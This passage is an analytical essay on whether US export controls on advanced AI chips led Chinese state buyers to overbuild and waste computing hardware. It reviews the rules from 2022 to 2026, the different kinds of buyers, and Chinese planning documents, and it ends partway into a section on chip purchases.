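# Whether Chip Export Controls Backfire by Prompting Wasteful State Purchases of Computing Hardware

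## What the US controls restrict and who buys computing hardware in China

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell China advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips or the tools to make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these export controls. They were originally meant to keep Chinese organisations short of compute, meaning the processing power used to train and run AI models and the chips that supply it. One objection is that the controls convinced Chinese officials that compute was a national priority, so state-owned firms and local governments bought hardware for political reasons and left much of it idle. Assessing this objection requires knowing which chips Chinese buyers could get at a given date, since that changed almost every year, and who the buyers are, since a phone company and a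 city government buy computers for very different reasons.

### What an AI chip does

An AI chip is a processor that does many simple multiplications and additions at the same time. Most AI chips descend from graphics processing units (GPUs), which the US company Nvidia first sold for video games, and people in the industry often use the two terms interchangeably. An AI model is a very long list of numbers. Engineers train it by running examples through it and adjusting the numbers a little each time. Training and inference, which means running the finished model to answer requests, both consist mostly of multiplication.

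Training a large AI model takes many chips working together. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, trained in 2024, took about 31 million hours of chip time on Nvidia's H100, or some 3,500 years on a single chip. Meta used about 16,000 H100s and finished in under three months. Engineers split the work by giving each chip a share of the data or of the model, and the chips exchange results after every step. The links between chips therefore have to be fast, and one slow or broken chip can hold up thousands of others. For the same reason, sixteen data centres of a thousand chips each, in different cities, are a poor substitute for one data centre of sixteen thousand. They can still do inference, where a request usually needs only a handful of chips.

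Memory matters as much as arithmetic in an AI chip, because a processor does nothing while it waits for data. Chip designers therefore place stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right beside the processor. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an estimate that HBM accounts for roughly half the cost of manufacturing an Nvidia AI chip. Each chip sells for tens of thousands of dollars, and a leading data centre, with as many as 100,000 of them, costs billions. CSIS points out that a commercial operator cannot afford to leave such expensive chips idle for most of the day. Reports of idle chips in China therefore raise the suspicion that the buyers had a goal other than revenue.

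### What the controls are for

According to CSIS, the 2022 and 2023 rules aimed to cut China off from advanced AI chips, stop it from buying or making substitutes, and reduce the loss to US companies by letting them keep selling weaker products. The third aim explains why Nvidia kept responding to new BIS limits by designing chips for China that fell just below them.

The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), described the long-term goal as limiting the compute that Chinese companies can use for frontier AI, both military and civilian. Sihao Huang, a technology policy fellow at the research organisation RAND, gave another reason on the 80,000 Hours podcast in mid-2024, arguing that a comfortable lead over China lets the United States slow down and regulate its own AI systems without worrying that a rival is about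 to overtake it.

By 2026 the aim of the controls had become less clear. That January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) opened the way to sales of a stronger Nvidia chip, and its head, Jeffrey Kessler, said in a BIS statement that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Keeping Chinese customers on American hardware is a different goal from limiting their access to it. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, concluded that the US government had never settled whether it wanted to cap China's AI capability, slow its growth, or only influence the conditions under which it grows. Whether the controls backfired depends on which of these aims they are judged against.

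### The rules in order

In October 2022, BIS required a licence to export Nvidia's A100 and H100 to China and adopted a presumption of denial, meaning it would normally refuse. The rule covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing speed and the speed of links to other chips. Nvidia slowed the links and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. Chinese firms stockpiled both, and Huang credited those stockpiles with much of the firms' progress up to mid-2024. The same package restricted exports of US chipmaking tools to Chinese factories that make advanced chips.

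In October 2023, BIS replaced the test for link speed with a main test based on total processing performance (TPP), which barred the A800 and H800. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. The H800 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 15,832, above the main limit of 4,800. A second test, for performance relative to the chip's area, restricted some smaller chips. Nvidia's next product for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368. It was weak for training but quite good for inference because it kept plenty of fast memory. From November 2023, the licence requirement also applied to Chinese companies operating abroad.

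Chinese firms could buy HBM in large volumes until December 2024, when BIS barred sales to China of any type with a bandwidth above 3.3 gigabytes a second per square millimetre of package. According to CSIS, this left HBM2, which dates from 2016, on sale under strict conditions but blocked HBM2e and everything later. Buyers could not put even the permitted memory into AI chips. The rule targeted domestic chips (AI chips that Chinese firms design), above all Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C. Huawei then got most of its HBM from Samsung of South Korea.

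In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 also needed a licence, and sales stopped. The government reversed the decision in July, and in August it granted licences in return for 15 per cent of the revenue.

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, and its competitor AMD the MI325X, for a 25 per cent fee, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the presumption of denial for these chips with case-by-case review, in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). According to Tang and Tran, shipments to China may not exceed half of equivalent shipments to US users, exporters must show that US orders will not suffer, and the chips must pass through a US testing laboratory, where the government collects its 25 per cent as a tariff. The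 H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips still could not be sold to China.

On 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items for Entities* (2026) that a Chinese company's subsidiary in a country such as Malaysia needs a licence to buy advanced chips. BIS described this as a rule from November 2023 that was still in force. Doubt had arisen because the Biden administration moved the requirement into a new worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, and the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the scheme. Trade lawyers who spoke to Liu (2026) for *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* also considered the guidance more a clarification than a new restriction.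 Some Chinese firms had evidently read the law differently and bought chips such as Nvidia's GB200 through subsidiaries. Tom's Hardware, in *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy*, relayed a figure in the hundreds of thousands, but it comes from a single unnamed source.

Chinese firms could still rent chips owned by others in third countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) of compute. An H200 is rated at 15,832 TPP, so the threshold equals about 760 H200s, a small fraction of what a frontier training run uses. Exporters now also need licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. US officials see a higher risk of diversion to China in those countries, the Associated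 Press reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

US approvals have been a poor guide to how many chips reach China. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported Kessler's testimony to Congress in July that very few H200s had reached China. In November, the House Foreign Affairs Committee disclosed that companies had applied to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000 (*Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). Two days earlier, Nvidia had told investors that it was no longer shipping the H200 there. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of that generation to China in the previous quarter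 and gave no reason for stopping, though Beijing had been restricting imports.

### Three groups of buyers

Most of the hardware in China goes to three kinds of organisation.

The large private technology firms include Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. They pay for chips out of profits from shopping, games and advertising, and by selling shares and bonds. Their managers answer to founders, boards and investors, who can see a bad investment in the accounts within a year or two. In mid-2024, Huang counted four or five Chinese developers that were each training a model to match OpenAI's GPT-4, and described a price war in which they cut prices by 90 per cent or more. Firms competing this hard want chips that work well immediately, and have every reason to keep them in use. Regulators can still block their imports or press them to buy domestic chips. The US Department of War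 lists Alibaba and Tencent as Chinese Military Companies.

China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, the state telecom operators, run the country's phone and broadband networks and also sell cloud computing. They have a large, steady income from subscribers' monthly bills and can borrow cheaply from state banks. All three have outside shareholders, but the central government controls them through the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC). The Communist Party's personnel department chooses their top executives, who hold a rank equivalent to vice-minister and move between posts much as officials do. In 2019 the Party moved Yang Jie from head of China Telecom to head of China Mobile, its main competitor. These executives have to show both that the company makes a profit and that it serves national policy.

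Local governments, the most varied group of buyers, get their money from a share of taxes, transfers from Beijing, sales of land-use rights and borrowing. Land sales have fallen steeply since the property market turned down in 2021. Much of the borrowing goes through financing vehicles, which are city-owned companies that borrow from banks and bond investors to build roads, industrial parks and, more recently, intelligent computing centres (the Chinese term for data centres built around AI chips). Provinces can also issue special-purpose bonds and pass the money to their cities for particular projects. The project's income is supposed to repay the bond, which rewards city officials for forecasting high income when they apply. The managers of a city-owned company answer to the mayor and the city's Party secretary. If the company loses money, lenders usually expect the government to rescue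 it or roll over the debt. The Hungarian economist János Kornai called this expectation of rescue a soft budget constraint, and it makes a firm less careful about what it buys.

A state buyer here means a telecom operator or other central state-owned firm, a local government or its companies, or a state-funded institution. State and private buyers can be hard to separate in practice, because the organisation that pays for a chip may not be the one that uses it. For example, a city company may own the data centre and the chips, a telecom operator may run them, and a private AI firm may rent them.

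### How a central priority reaches a city or a state firm

When China's leadership wants more computing capacity, the goal first appears in a national document, often a five-year plan, whose numerical targets are either "binding" or "expected". Ministries turn it into action plans with dates and quantities. Each province then writes its own version, and each city follows. To be sure of meeting their own targets, officials at every level tend to set higher ones for the level below, a habit known in Chinese by a stock phrase that roughly means "adding weight at every layer". Local plans can therefore add up to far more capacity than the central government asked for.

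The plans come with subsidies. A city may offer a computing project cheap land, discounted electricity or a share of the equipment cost, and may give local firms vouchers that cover part of their bill for rented compute. These subsidies can make a project that would lose money at market prices look financially sound.

SASAC grades central state-owned firms every year. Since 2023 it has used total profit and five ratios, covering debt, return on equity, research spending, labour productivity and cash flow. Most of these penalise waste. But SASAC also assigns strategic tasks, and it adds research spending back to profit when grading, so an executive can spend on a national priority without the full cost counting against the firm.

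Career incentives also encourage local officials to build computing centres, though scholars disagree about how strongly. Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou found in 2005 that provincial leaders with faster economic growth won promotion more often. In a 2012 study of the Party's upper ranks, Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu found no such reward for growth and gave more weight to factional ties. Either way, an ambitious official benefits from being seen to act on the leadership's priorities. City Party secretaries often move on after about three years, which is long enough to open a computing centre and report its capacity but often too short to find out whether anyone wants to use it.

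## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

Critics of the export controls claim that they gave city officials and state executives in China stronger incentives to overbuild computing centres, that state buyers wasted the hardware they then bought, and that the United States was worse off as a result. These officials and executives had reasons to overbuild whatever Washington did, so an empty data centre in western China is not in itself evidence about the controls. The claim fails if any step in the causal argument is false. Someone who gives each of five steps a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument about 17 per cent.

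### Five links

| Link | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The controls raise the political priority of compute | Plans, budgets or targets for compute that change soon after a US rule and cite it | The same targets in documents from before October 2022, or another event that explains the change |
| 2. State buyers respond by purchasing hardware | State orders that rise after the priority does, and faster than private orders | Orders that predate the change, or state and private orders that rise together |
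| 3. They buy for non-market reasons | No customer, workload or serious revenue forecast at the time of purchase | A plausible business case, or a reasonable fear of losing supply |
| 4. They use the hardware badly | Low use that persists long after opening, or chips busy with work of little value | Centres that fill up within a year or two |
| 5. The waste leaves the United States further from its own aim | A smaller US lead, by whatever measure the aim implies, than without the controls | A lead that is the same or larger |

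The first link is about compute, but much of the evidence on China's reaction is about chipmaking. A government can decide that it needs its own chip industry without deciding that it needs more data centres. Timing also makes the effect of the controls hard to isolate, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the first rule of October 2022, and interest in AI rose almost everywhere. China's reaction may also reflect a broader shift under Xi Jinping from growth and catching up towards national security, which *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026) describes.

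A non-market purchase, in the third link, is one that the buyer would not have made for expected revenue or for its own computing needs. Stockpiling usually does not qualify. After Washington halted sales of the H20 in April 2025, a firm that feared another cut-off could have had sound commercial reasons to buy two years' worth of chips and leave half of them in a warehouse. Purchases that were expected to earn revenue but failed to do so do not qualify either. TechSpot quoted Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser to RAND, who blamed inexperienced companies and local governments for "jumping on the hype train". If a city bought servers because it expected start-ups to rent them, that was a market purchase even if the start-ups never came.

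Figures on use also need careful interpretation. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), cited a "cloud utilization rate" of about 28 per cent in China against roughly 60 per cent in the United States. She attributed the gap to state firms and agencies keeping their computing in-house. The figure therefore seems to measure how widely organisations use cloud services, and is not evidence that 72 per cent of China's chips stand idle.

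The controls did not backfire, in the sense the fifth link requires, if they deprived China of a lot of compute and the state's response recovered only a little of it, even though that is less than their designers hoped for. Whether they backfired also depends on their aim. The Biden administration wanted as large a lead as possible in the most advanced chips and in AI, according to a Council on Foreign Relations briefing. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, described the aim as the largest possible lead in total computing power, and put the US advantage in AI supercomputing at about fivefold. An idle chip in China does not narrow that lead in practice. But if the aim is to keep Chinese customers on American hardware, as US officials suggested in 2026, an order for Huawei chips is a loss whether or not the chips are used.

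### Who has made the claim

No author appears to have argued for every step of the claim. Different people have asserted different steps, and some of them doubt the step just before or after the one they assert.

*The Future of the China-US Chip War* (The Diplomat, 2023) gave an early, partial version of the claim. It noted that the Communist Party released its 20th Congress report days after the October 2022 controls, that the report called the trade conflict the "economic main battlefield", and that Xi saw no alternative to replacing market-based innovation with security-based planning. This comes close to the claim's first link, but Party officials had been drafting the report for most of a year, so little of it can have been a reaction to a nine-day-old rule.

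Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, made the causal claim outright in *@Asianometry & Dylan Patel*, a 2024 episode of the Dwarkesh podcast. He said that to some extent the sanctions had made China believe in the importance of semiconductors "more than anything else". He was talking about making chips. In the same conversation he said China was still not "scale-pilled", that is, not yet convinced that far larger training runs would produce far better AI. So two years into the controls, a prominent proponent of the first link did not think Beijing had made compute for AI its overriding priority.

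Schaefer describes much of the middle of the causal chain. She wrote that local governments had raced to build data centres to meet regional targets, often without considering demand or whether the local grid could power them. But she did not blame the controls for this race. In her account, the controls are now pushing policy the other way, towards pooling capacity nationally and getting more out of hardware China already has. Tom's Hardware's *China's AI data center boom goes bust* also gave other causes for the building boom, namely generative AI and the property slump.

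The closest thing to a statistical test concerns research budgets. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* compared changes in spending at Chinese firms on the Entity List, the US government's register of organisations that exporters need a licence to supply, with changes at other firms. It found that being put on the list raised the intensity of research spending by 16.58 per cent in the following year, partly through government subsidies, and that the effect was stronger at state-owned firms. Innovation output barely changed or fell. This looks very much like the waste claim, except that the extra spending went on research instead of computing hardware.

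Hayakawa and Yang (2025) reached a conflicting result in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*. They matched firms on the Entity List with similar unlisted firms, using data from 2015 to 2022, and found no increase in research spending. Even if the two studies agreed, they would be weak evidence about data centres, because the Entity List names particular firms and leaves others for comparison, whereas the chip controls apply to all of China at once.

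### Idle chips, weak chips and failed factories

People who say that the controls caused waste may mean different things. One version of the claim is that state buyers take scarce foreign chips, mainly Nvidia's, and leave them idle. China's loss then depends on displacement, the share of those chips that more productive buyers would otherwise have obtained. Schaefer's account suggests that displacement is substantial. She describes scattered data centres competing for the same limited pool of AI chips and using them less efficiently than a large cloud company would.

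For a time, falling rents suggested that idle chips did not deprive other users of much. TechSpot reported that the monthly rent for a server with eight Nvidia H100s fell from a peak of around 180,000 yuan to 75,000. In *The State of Chinese AI*, written in November 2024, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern took low chip prices to be mostly a sign of weak demand, though he called this part of an extreme bear case that he did not hold too strongly. Even if anyone who wanted a few H100s could rent them cheaply, a developer that needed ten thousand in one building was still short.

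By early 2026 the shortage was more widespread. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, had to cap new sign-ups for its coding product at 20 per cent of their earlier daily level because its servers could not keep up, according to Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working*. An idle Nvidia chip was probably a bigger loss to China by then than it had been in 2024.

Private companies may also use chips that the state owns. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggested that China's big technology firms rely as much on state-backed data centres as on their own. It offered this as one possible reason why, by Goldman Sachs's estimate, the top US cloud companies outspent the four largest Chinese firms on AI infrastructure by about eight to one. If Alibaba rents chips that a city bought, the displacement may be close to zero.

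A different version of the claim concerns domestic chips. State buyers who cannot get Nvidia's chips, or are not allowed to use them, turn to Huawei's Ascend chips, which are less powerful and require developers to rewrite code. The waste here is the extra money, electricity and engineering time, which a utilisation rate would not measure because the chips may be in use all day. Beijing has barred state-funded data centres from using foreign AI chips, according to OODA Loop's *China's AI Chip Pivot Accelerates as US Export Restrictions Bite*. The newsletter AI Central reported that Shanghai and other cities had begun to require state-owned centres to source more than half of their chips domestically.

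In this version, it is hard to tell who caused the switch. In January 2026, the month Washington cleared the H200 for sale, Chinese customs agents received instructions to block it. Brookings' *Ball game's over* reported that by mid-May Chinese companies had not bought any. By then, state buyers were using Ascend chips partly because their own government insisted. A critic of the controls can reply that Beijing insisted because it had learned from the controls not to depend on the United States, but that reply depends entirely on the first link.

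The last version of the claim is about state money spent on chip factories that fail. No one acquires any compute in this case, and the loss falls on China's capacity to make chips. Such failures, and the state support behind them, predate the controls. Wuhan Hongxin, a chipmaker backed by a district government, folded in 2021 without producing a chip. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* traces the drive for self-sufficiency to a 2006 national plan and notes that the toolmaker Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021 alone. To blame the controls for failed factories, a critic would have to show that spending or the failure rate rose after October 2022 by more than the earlier trend would predict.

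### The better-known objection

A more common argument in Washington is that the controls speed up Chinese chip development. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argued that the harder it is for China to get American chips, the more it will invest in its own, and the larger the market Huawei can expect. Nvidia makes the same argument, and Tech Policy Press' *The Rise and Fall of Nvidia's Geopolitical Strategy* pointed out that the company has an obvious interest in doing so, since it sees China as a $50 billion opportunity.

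This objection assumes that the state's money is well spent, while the waste claim assumes that much of it is not, so evidence for one often counts against the other. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi in February 2025 that breakthroughs had eased his earlier worries about advanced chips. Ren also said he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies towards over 70 per cent self-sufficiency by 2028. If he is right, a lot of the money was well spent. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that Huawei's total output of AI computing power was about 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 and will fall to 2 per cent in 2027, even on generous assumptions about its factories. Low output would not prove waste, because the controls also deny Huawei the tools and memory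 it needs.

Both objections can be partly true. A city may buy Ascend chips it has no use for, and Huawei may spend the proceeds on a better chip. A critic who raises both has to say which spending was productive.

### When China's waste is America's loss

Supporters of the controls can accept every report of idle chips and welcome the waste. Asia Society makes this argument about inferior hardware, which it calls "direct evidence of the strategic friction" that Washington wanted. It cites estimates that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, pays 40 to 50 per cent more than Taiwan's TSMC for an equivalent process, and that its yield of working chips is about a third of TSMC's. It also says Beijing has wasted billions on semiconductors since 2014.

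Gwern's essay extends the argument to foreign chips. In his view, the embargo works mainly by making it hard for any one owner to assemble a large, tightly connected cluster. He thinks even hundreds of thousands of H100s matter little at the frontier if they are spread out in groups of a dozen or a thousand, and that Washington would benefit if local governments scattered them further.

The argument that the waste is a gain for the controls is stronger for chips than for money, because Chinese state banks can lend a city another billion yuan but cannot supply it with high-bandwidth memory. Supporters who make this argument have to show that the controls caused the waste, just as critics do.

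Critics can answer that the hardware still exists. Patel estimated in 2024 that China was getting more than a million Nvidia chips a year, mostly H20s. US developers were moving to clusters of 100,000 chips, while the best Chinese models seemed to come from a company with 10,000 to 16,000. If China's leaders became convinced that scale mattered, he argued, they could put a million chips in one data centre, and China could build a gigawatt data centre in perhaps six months. Chips held by the state would presumably be the easiest to collect, since a mayor is less able than ByteDance to refuse Beijing.

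Such a reserve loses value every year as newer chips come out. Patel and his fellow guest Jon Y, who runs the Asianometry video channel, also saw drawbacks in centralising, including fewer independent experiments and the risk of a bad bureaucrat controlling everything. Beijing's existing national computing network is more modest. It leaves the chips where they are and sends work to centres with spare capacity. MERICS dates the network to 2021, before the controls. Scattered chips are poor for training, so the network is more likely to add inference capacity than to produce a frontier model.

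Domestic chipmakers gain too. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* attributes the growing adoption of Chinese AI processors to public investment and procurement mandates, along with fears about supply. Huawei gets paid for an Ascend chip even if the buyer never uses it. But buyers who leave chips idle report fewer bugs and write less software, and Huawei needs bug reports and software almost as much as the revenue. RAND's *Will China's Industrial Policy Help It Win the AI Race?* (2025) expected Beijing's strategy to help Chinese firms compete with American ones despite some waste.

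Whether compute moves from private companies to the state matters for some US aims but not others. If Washington is mainly worried about military use or the Party's control over AI, it should prefer that a games company own the chips. If it is concerned with total compute, the owner is irrelevant. Critics also say that the controls intensify the rivalry, and The Diplomat's account of Xi's turn to security fits that view. But this harm does not depend on waste, because Chinese leaders might resent the controls just as much if every chip in the country ran at full capacity.

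The case that export controls succeed is therefore strongest where Nvidia chips sit idle in small, scattered centres, and weakest where state orders keep Huawei's factories busy.

### Sun's feedback loop

Charles Sun, a policy analyst at the Yale School of Management, has made a related argument that does not depend on waste. Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, published by Lawfare in May, describes a loop with four steps:

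1. The controls reduce the supply of advanced foreign chips to Chinese firms.
2. The firms come to depend more on domestic compute, which the state subsidises and channels through its own programmes.
3. Dependence gives them more reason to follow state priorities. Nobody has to order them to, because subsidies make the politically favoured choice the cheaper one. One Beijing development zone, for example, refunds 40 per cent of a firm's computing costs if it uses domestic chips and 30 per cent if it does not.
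4. The firms then use every available route to the capabilities that earn further state support. One route is distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one, in this case an American one.

Distillation leads Americans to call for tighter controls, and the loop begins again.

According to Sun, the loop holds only while domestic compute is good enough to produce competitive models. If Chinese chips fell too far behind foreign ones, firms would depend on inadequate hardware and would fail instead of aligning with the state. He thinks China has not reached that point, and cites the researcher Lennart Heim, who has acknowledged that China can still develop competitive individual models because frontier training uses only a fraction of total compute.

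Sun's loop and the waste claim both start with the US restriction and end with a policy that works against its own purpose, but the steps in between differ. The main actors in Sun's loop are AI firms, which respond sensibly to prices, and he does not accuse them of waste. He also describes cities competing to do more than Beijing asks, which resembles the second link of the waste claim. But he treats both that competition and the central government's signals as domestic Chinese matters beyond American reach, so he gives little support to the idea that the controls prompted them.

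The two arguments are also in tension, because more waste should weaken Sun's loop. If state buyers use hardware badly, less domestic compute is left for the firms that depend on it, which brings the loop closer to breaking down.

As support, Sun quotes Kyle Chan, who told a House committee in April 2026 that the controls had prompted a "whole-of-nation effort" to build a domestic semiconductor supply chain. Chan was describing chipmaking, so his testimony fits the better-known objection more closely than it fits Sun's account of firms and subsidies. The H200 is harder for Sun to explain, because his loop starts with Washington restricting supply, but in early 2026 Washington was offering more chips and Beijing turned them down.

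## Did the controls make computing power a higher political priority?

Chinese leaders wanted a domestic chip industry and a national network of data centres well before October 2022, and they had put money and numerical targets behind both. The controls may still have raised the priority of either goal. Testing this requires comparing plans, funds and orders from before and after the controls, and distinguishing three goals: making chips, building computing capacity, and buying chips to fill it. US policy very probably raised the priority of making chips, although much of that rise came in 2018 and 2019. The waste claim depends more on whether it raised the priority of building computing capacity, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

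### Making chips

The longest run of figures is for the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund, through which the finance ministry, state banks and other investors put money into chip companies. According to Caixin's *China's Big Fund III Has Record Capital but Faces Larger Hurdles* (2024), the fund started with 138.7 billion yuan in 2014, raised 204.2 billion for a second phase in 2019 and registered 344 billion (about $47.5 billion) for a third in May 2024, slightly more than the first two combined. MNI's *China Establishes National Fund For Integrated Circuit* (2024) reported that six big state banks pledged 114 billion yuan of the third phase.

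The fund was already growing before that increase. The second phase was 47 per cent larger than the first. If the third had grown by the same proportion, it would have reached about 300 billion yuan. The actual figure was about 14 per cent higher, though this projection is based on only two phases. The second phase, in 2019, is also an imperfect baseline because the United States had already imposed export controls on two Chinese telecoms companies, ZTE in April 2018 and Huawei in May 2019.

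According to CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, semiconductor self-sufficiency had been a top industrial priority since the first phase of the Big Fund, and the turning point came when the ZTE and Huawei cases made it a top national security priority as well. Companies acted on the change; by May 2021, the memory chipmaker YMTC had spent two years removing American suppliers from its production, with more than 800 staff working on it full time. A good part of China's reaction to US pressure was therefore under way before the controls at issue here.

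Chinese policy did change after the controls began. In March 2023, five months after the first rule, the government reportedly put Huawei, the chipmaker SMIC and the toolmakers AMEC and Naura at the centre of a new self-reliance initiative. Three years later, Premier Li Qiang listed integrated circuits first among the "emerging pillar industries" to foster in the State Council's *Report on the Work of the Government*. Chan (2026), the Brookings fellow whose testimony to Congress Sun quoted, reports that the five-year plan for 2026–2030 calls for "extraordinary measures" on semiconductors. Chan says those measures are meant to break through the US-led controls.

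Making chips is therefore an old goal that has grown. Journalists have cited US restrictions as the reason more readily than officials have. Caixin's *China Piles $47.5 Billion Into ‘Big Fund III’ to Boost Chip Development* (2024) placed the fund's third phase in the context of "an escalating technology race with the United States", and the state-run Global Times linked it to American protectionism and restrictions. Both outlets were explaining the fund to readers, not quoting its founding documents.

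### Building computing capacity

In July 2021 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) issued a three-year plan for data centres. Yang (2021) reports in the China Securities Journal, in *新型数据中心建设强调提高算力与绿色发展*, that it was the first such plan to set a target for computing power itself. MIIT aimed for more than 120 EFLOPS by the end of 2021 and more than 200 by the end of 2023. One EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations a second, roughly the output of two million ordinary laptops.

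According to the official explanation carried by China Electronics News (2021), MIIT had given more weight to measures of quality, such as utilisation and energy efficiency, and less to size. It also wanted average utilisation above 60 per cent by the end of 2023. A Beijing Municipal Government glossary, *名词解释*, defines data centre utilisation as the share of racks in use. By that definition, a centre could meet the target with every rack occupied and most of its processors idle.

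The same year, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, announced Eastern Data, Western Computing, a programme to move computing work from the crowded coast to western provinces with cheap land and power. Sixth Tone's *Can China's Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?* gives the NDRC's cost estimate as up to 400 billion yuan, more than the third phase of the Big Fund. *Green data centers in focus* (Fan, 2021) reports that by December 2021 the commission was already issuing guidance to prevent haphazard building. So ten months before the first US rule, Beijing already had a national building programme and was worried about overbuilding.

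Rivalry with the United States was part of the thinking too. The *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021), by MIIT's think tank CAICT, called computing power "a new focus of strategic competition" and cited American, Japanese and European programmes as evidence. It also warned of a serious "chokepoint" problem in computing equipment. It traced official interest in intelligent computing centres to April 2020, when the NDRC first listed them as infrastructure, and named Shanghai, Guangzhou, Jinan, Wuhan and Shenzhen among the places already investing in them.

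The main document from after the controls is MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), dated 8 October 2023. Its targets can be set beside those of 2021:

| | 2021 plan: end of 2021 | 2021 plan: end of 2023 | 2023 plan: 2023 | 2023 plan: 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute (EFLOPS) | 120 | 200 | 220 | 300 |
| Share for AI and similar work | none set | 10% ("high-performance") | 25% ("intelligent") | 35% ("intelligent") |
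| Intelligent computing centres | none set | none set | 30 | 50 |

Each plan aimed to add 80 EFLOPS over two years, an increase of 67 per cent in the earlier plan and 36 per cent in the later one. The planners therefore did not aim to expand total compute any faster after the controls.

They did ask for more AI computing. The Beijing glossary describes high-performance computing as the kind that GPUs provide, so the two shares in the table may measure roughly the same thing. If they do, the goal for the end of 2023 rose from about 20 EFLOPS to 55. But the ministries published the second figure less than three months before the deadline, so it can have been little more than an estimate of existing capacity. The target of 50 centres was also a smaller increase than it seems. CAICT's *中国算力发展指数白皮书* (2022), published a month after the first controls, counted nearly 20 intelligent computing centres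 in operation and more than 20 under construction. Around four-fifths of the 2025 target was therefore already operating or being built before the controls could have had much effect.

The list of signatories is a clearer sign of higher priority. MIIT issued the 2021 plan, while six bodies, including the central bank and SASAC, signed its successor. SASAC grades the central state-owned firms, so it has a way to influence their executives that an industry ministry lacks. Its signature is not an order to buy, however, since the plan sets no quota for any company. The signatories asked for "a market demand orientation" and for closer scrutiny of new projects in areas where less than half the existing rack space was in use.

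The ministries gave the digital economy, industrial upgrading, scientific progress and better public services as their reasons for building. They did not list foreign restrictions as a reason, though they came close in a passage on supply chains, where they wanted "independently controllable" solutions. The plan also came out nine days before Washington tightened the chip rules in October 2023, so it cannot have been a response to that round.

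SASAC's instructions to its firms are better evidence than the plan. In February 2024 it told them to build intelligent computing centres faster, according to *SOEs' AI push may transform industries* (Zhong, 2024). *Central SOEs key engines of 'AI Plus' industrial push* (Zhong, 2026) reported that in January 2026 it announced a dedicated AI strategy for them for 2026–2030. At a meeting the next month, its chairman, Zhang Yuzhuo, urged the firms to "raise their political stance", and the commission called for a greater sense of urgency and more "effective investment in computing power". The stated context was global AI trends and the new five-year plan, according to *AI sector urged to better serve overall development* (Ren, 2026).

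An executive who heard all this would conclude that compute had become a higher political priority, but the controls may not be the reason. The first of these instructions came sixteen months after the first US rule, and the release of ChatGPT, within weeks of that rule, could explain them just as well.

The State Council's recent documents are more about using AI than about owning hardware. *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) calls for AI agents and smart devices to reach a penetration rate above 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. It sets no numerical target for compute, though one of its supporting points covers AI chips, very large computing clusters and a better national layout of capacity. In the 2026 Government Work Report, Li promised new projects on "hyper-scale intelligent computing clusters", along with nationwide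 monitoring and distribution of computing capacity. The clusters are more ambitious than anything in the 2021 plan, while the monitoring and distribution continue the earlier effort to make scattered centres work as one network. Neither document gives US controls as the reason for more compute.

### Buying chips

None of these plans sets a target for how many chips state buyers should purchase or how much they should spend on them, but after 2022 officials took more interest in whose chips they bought.

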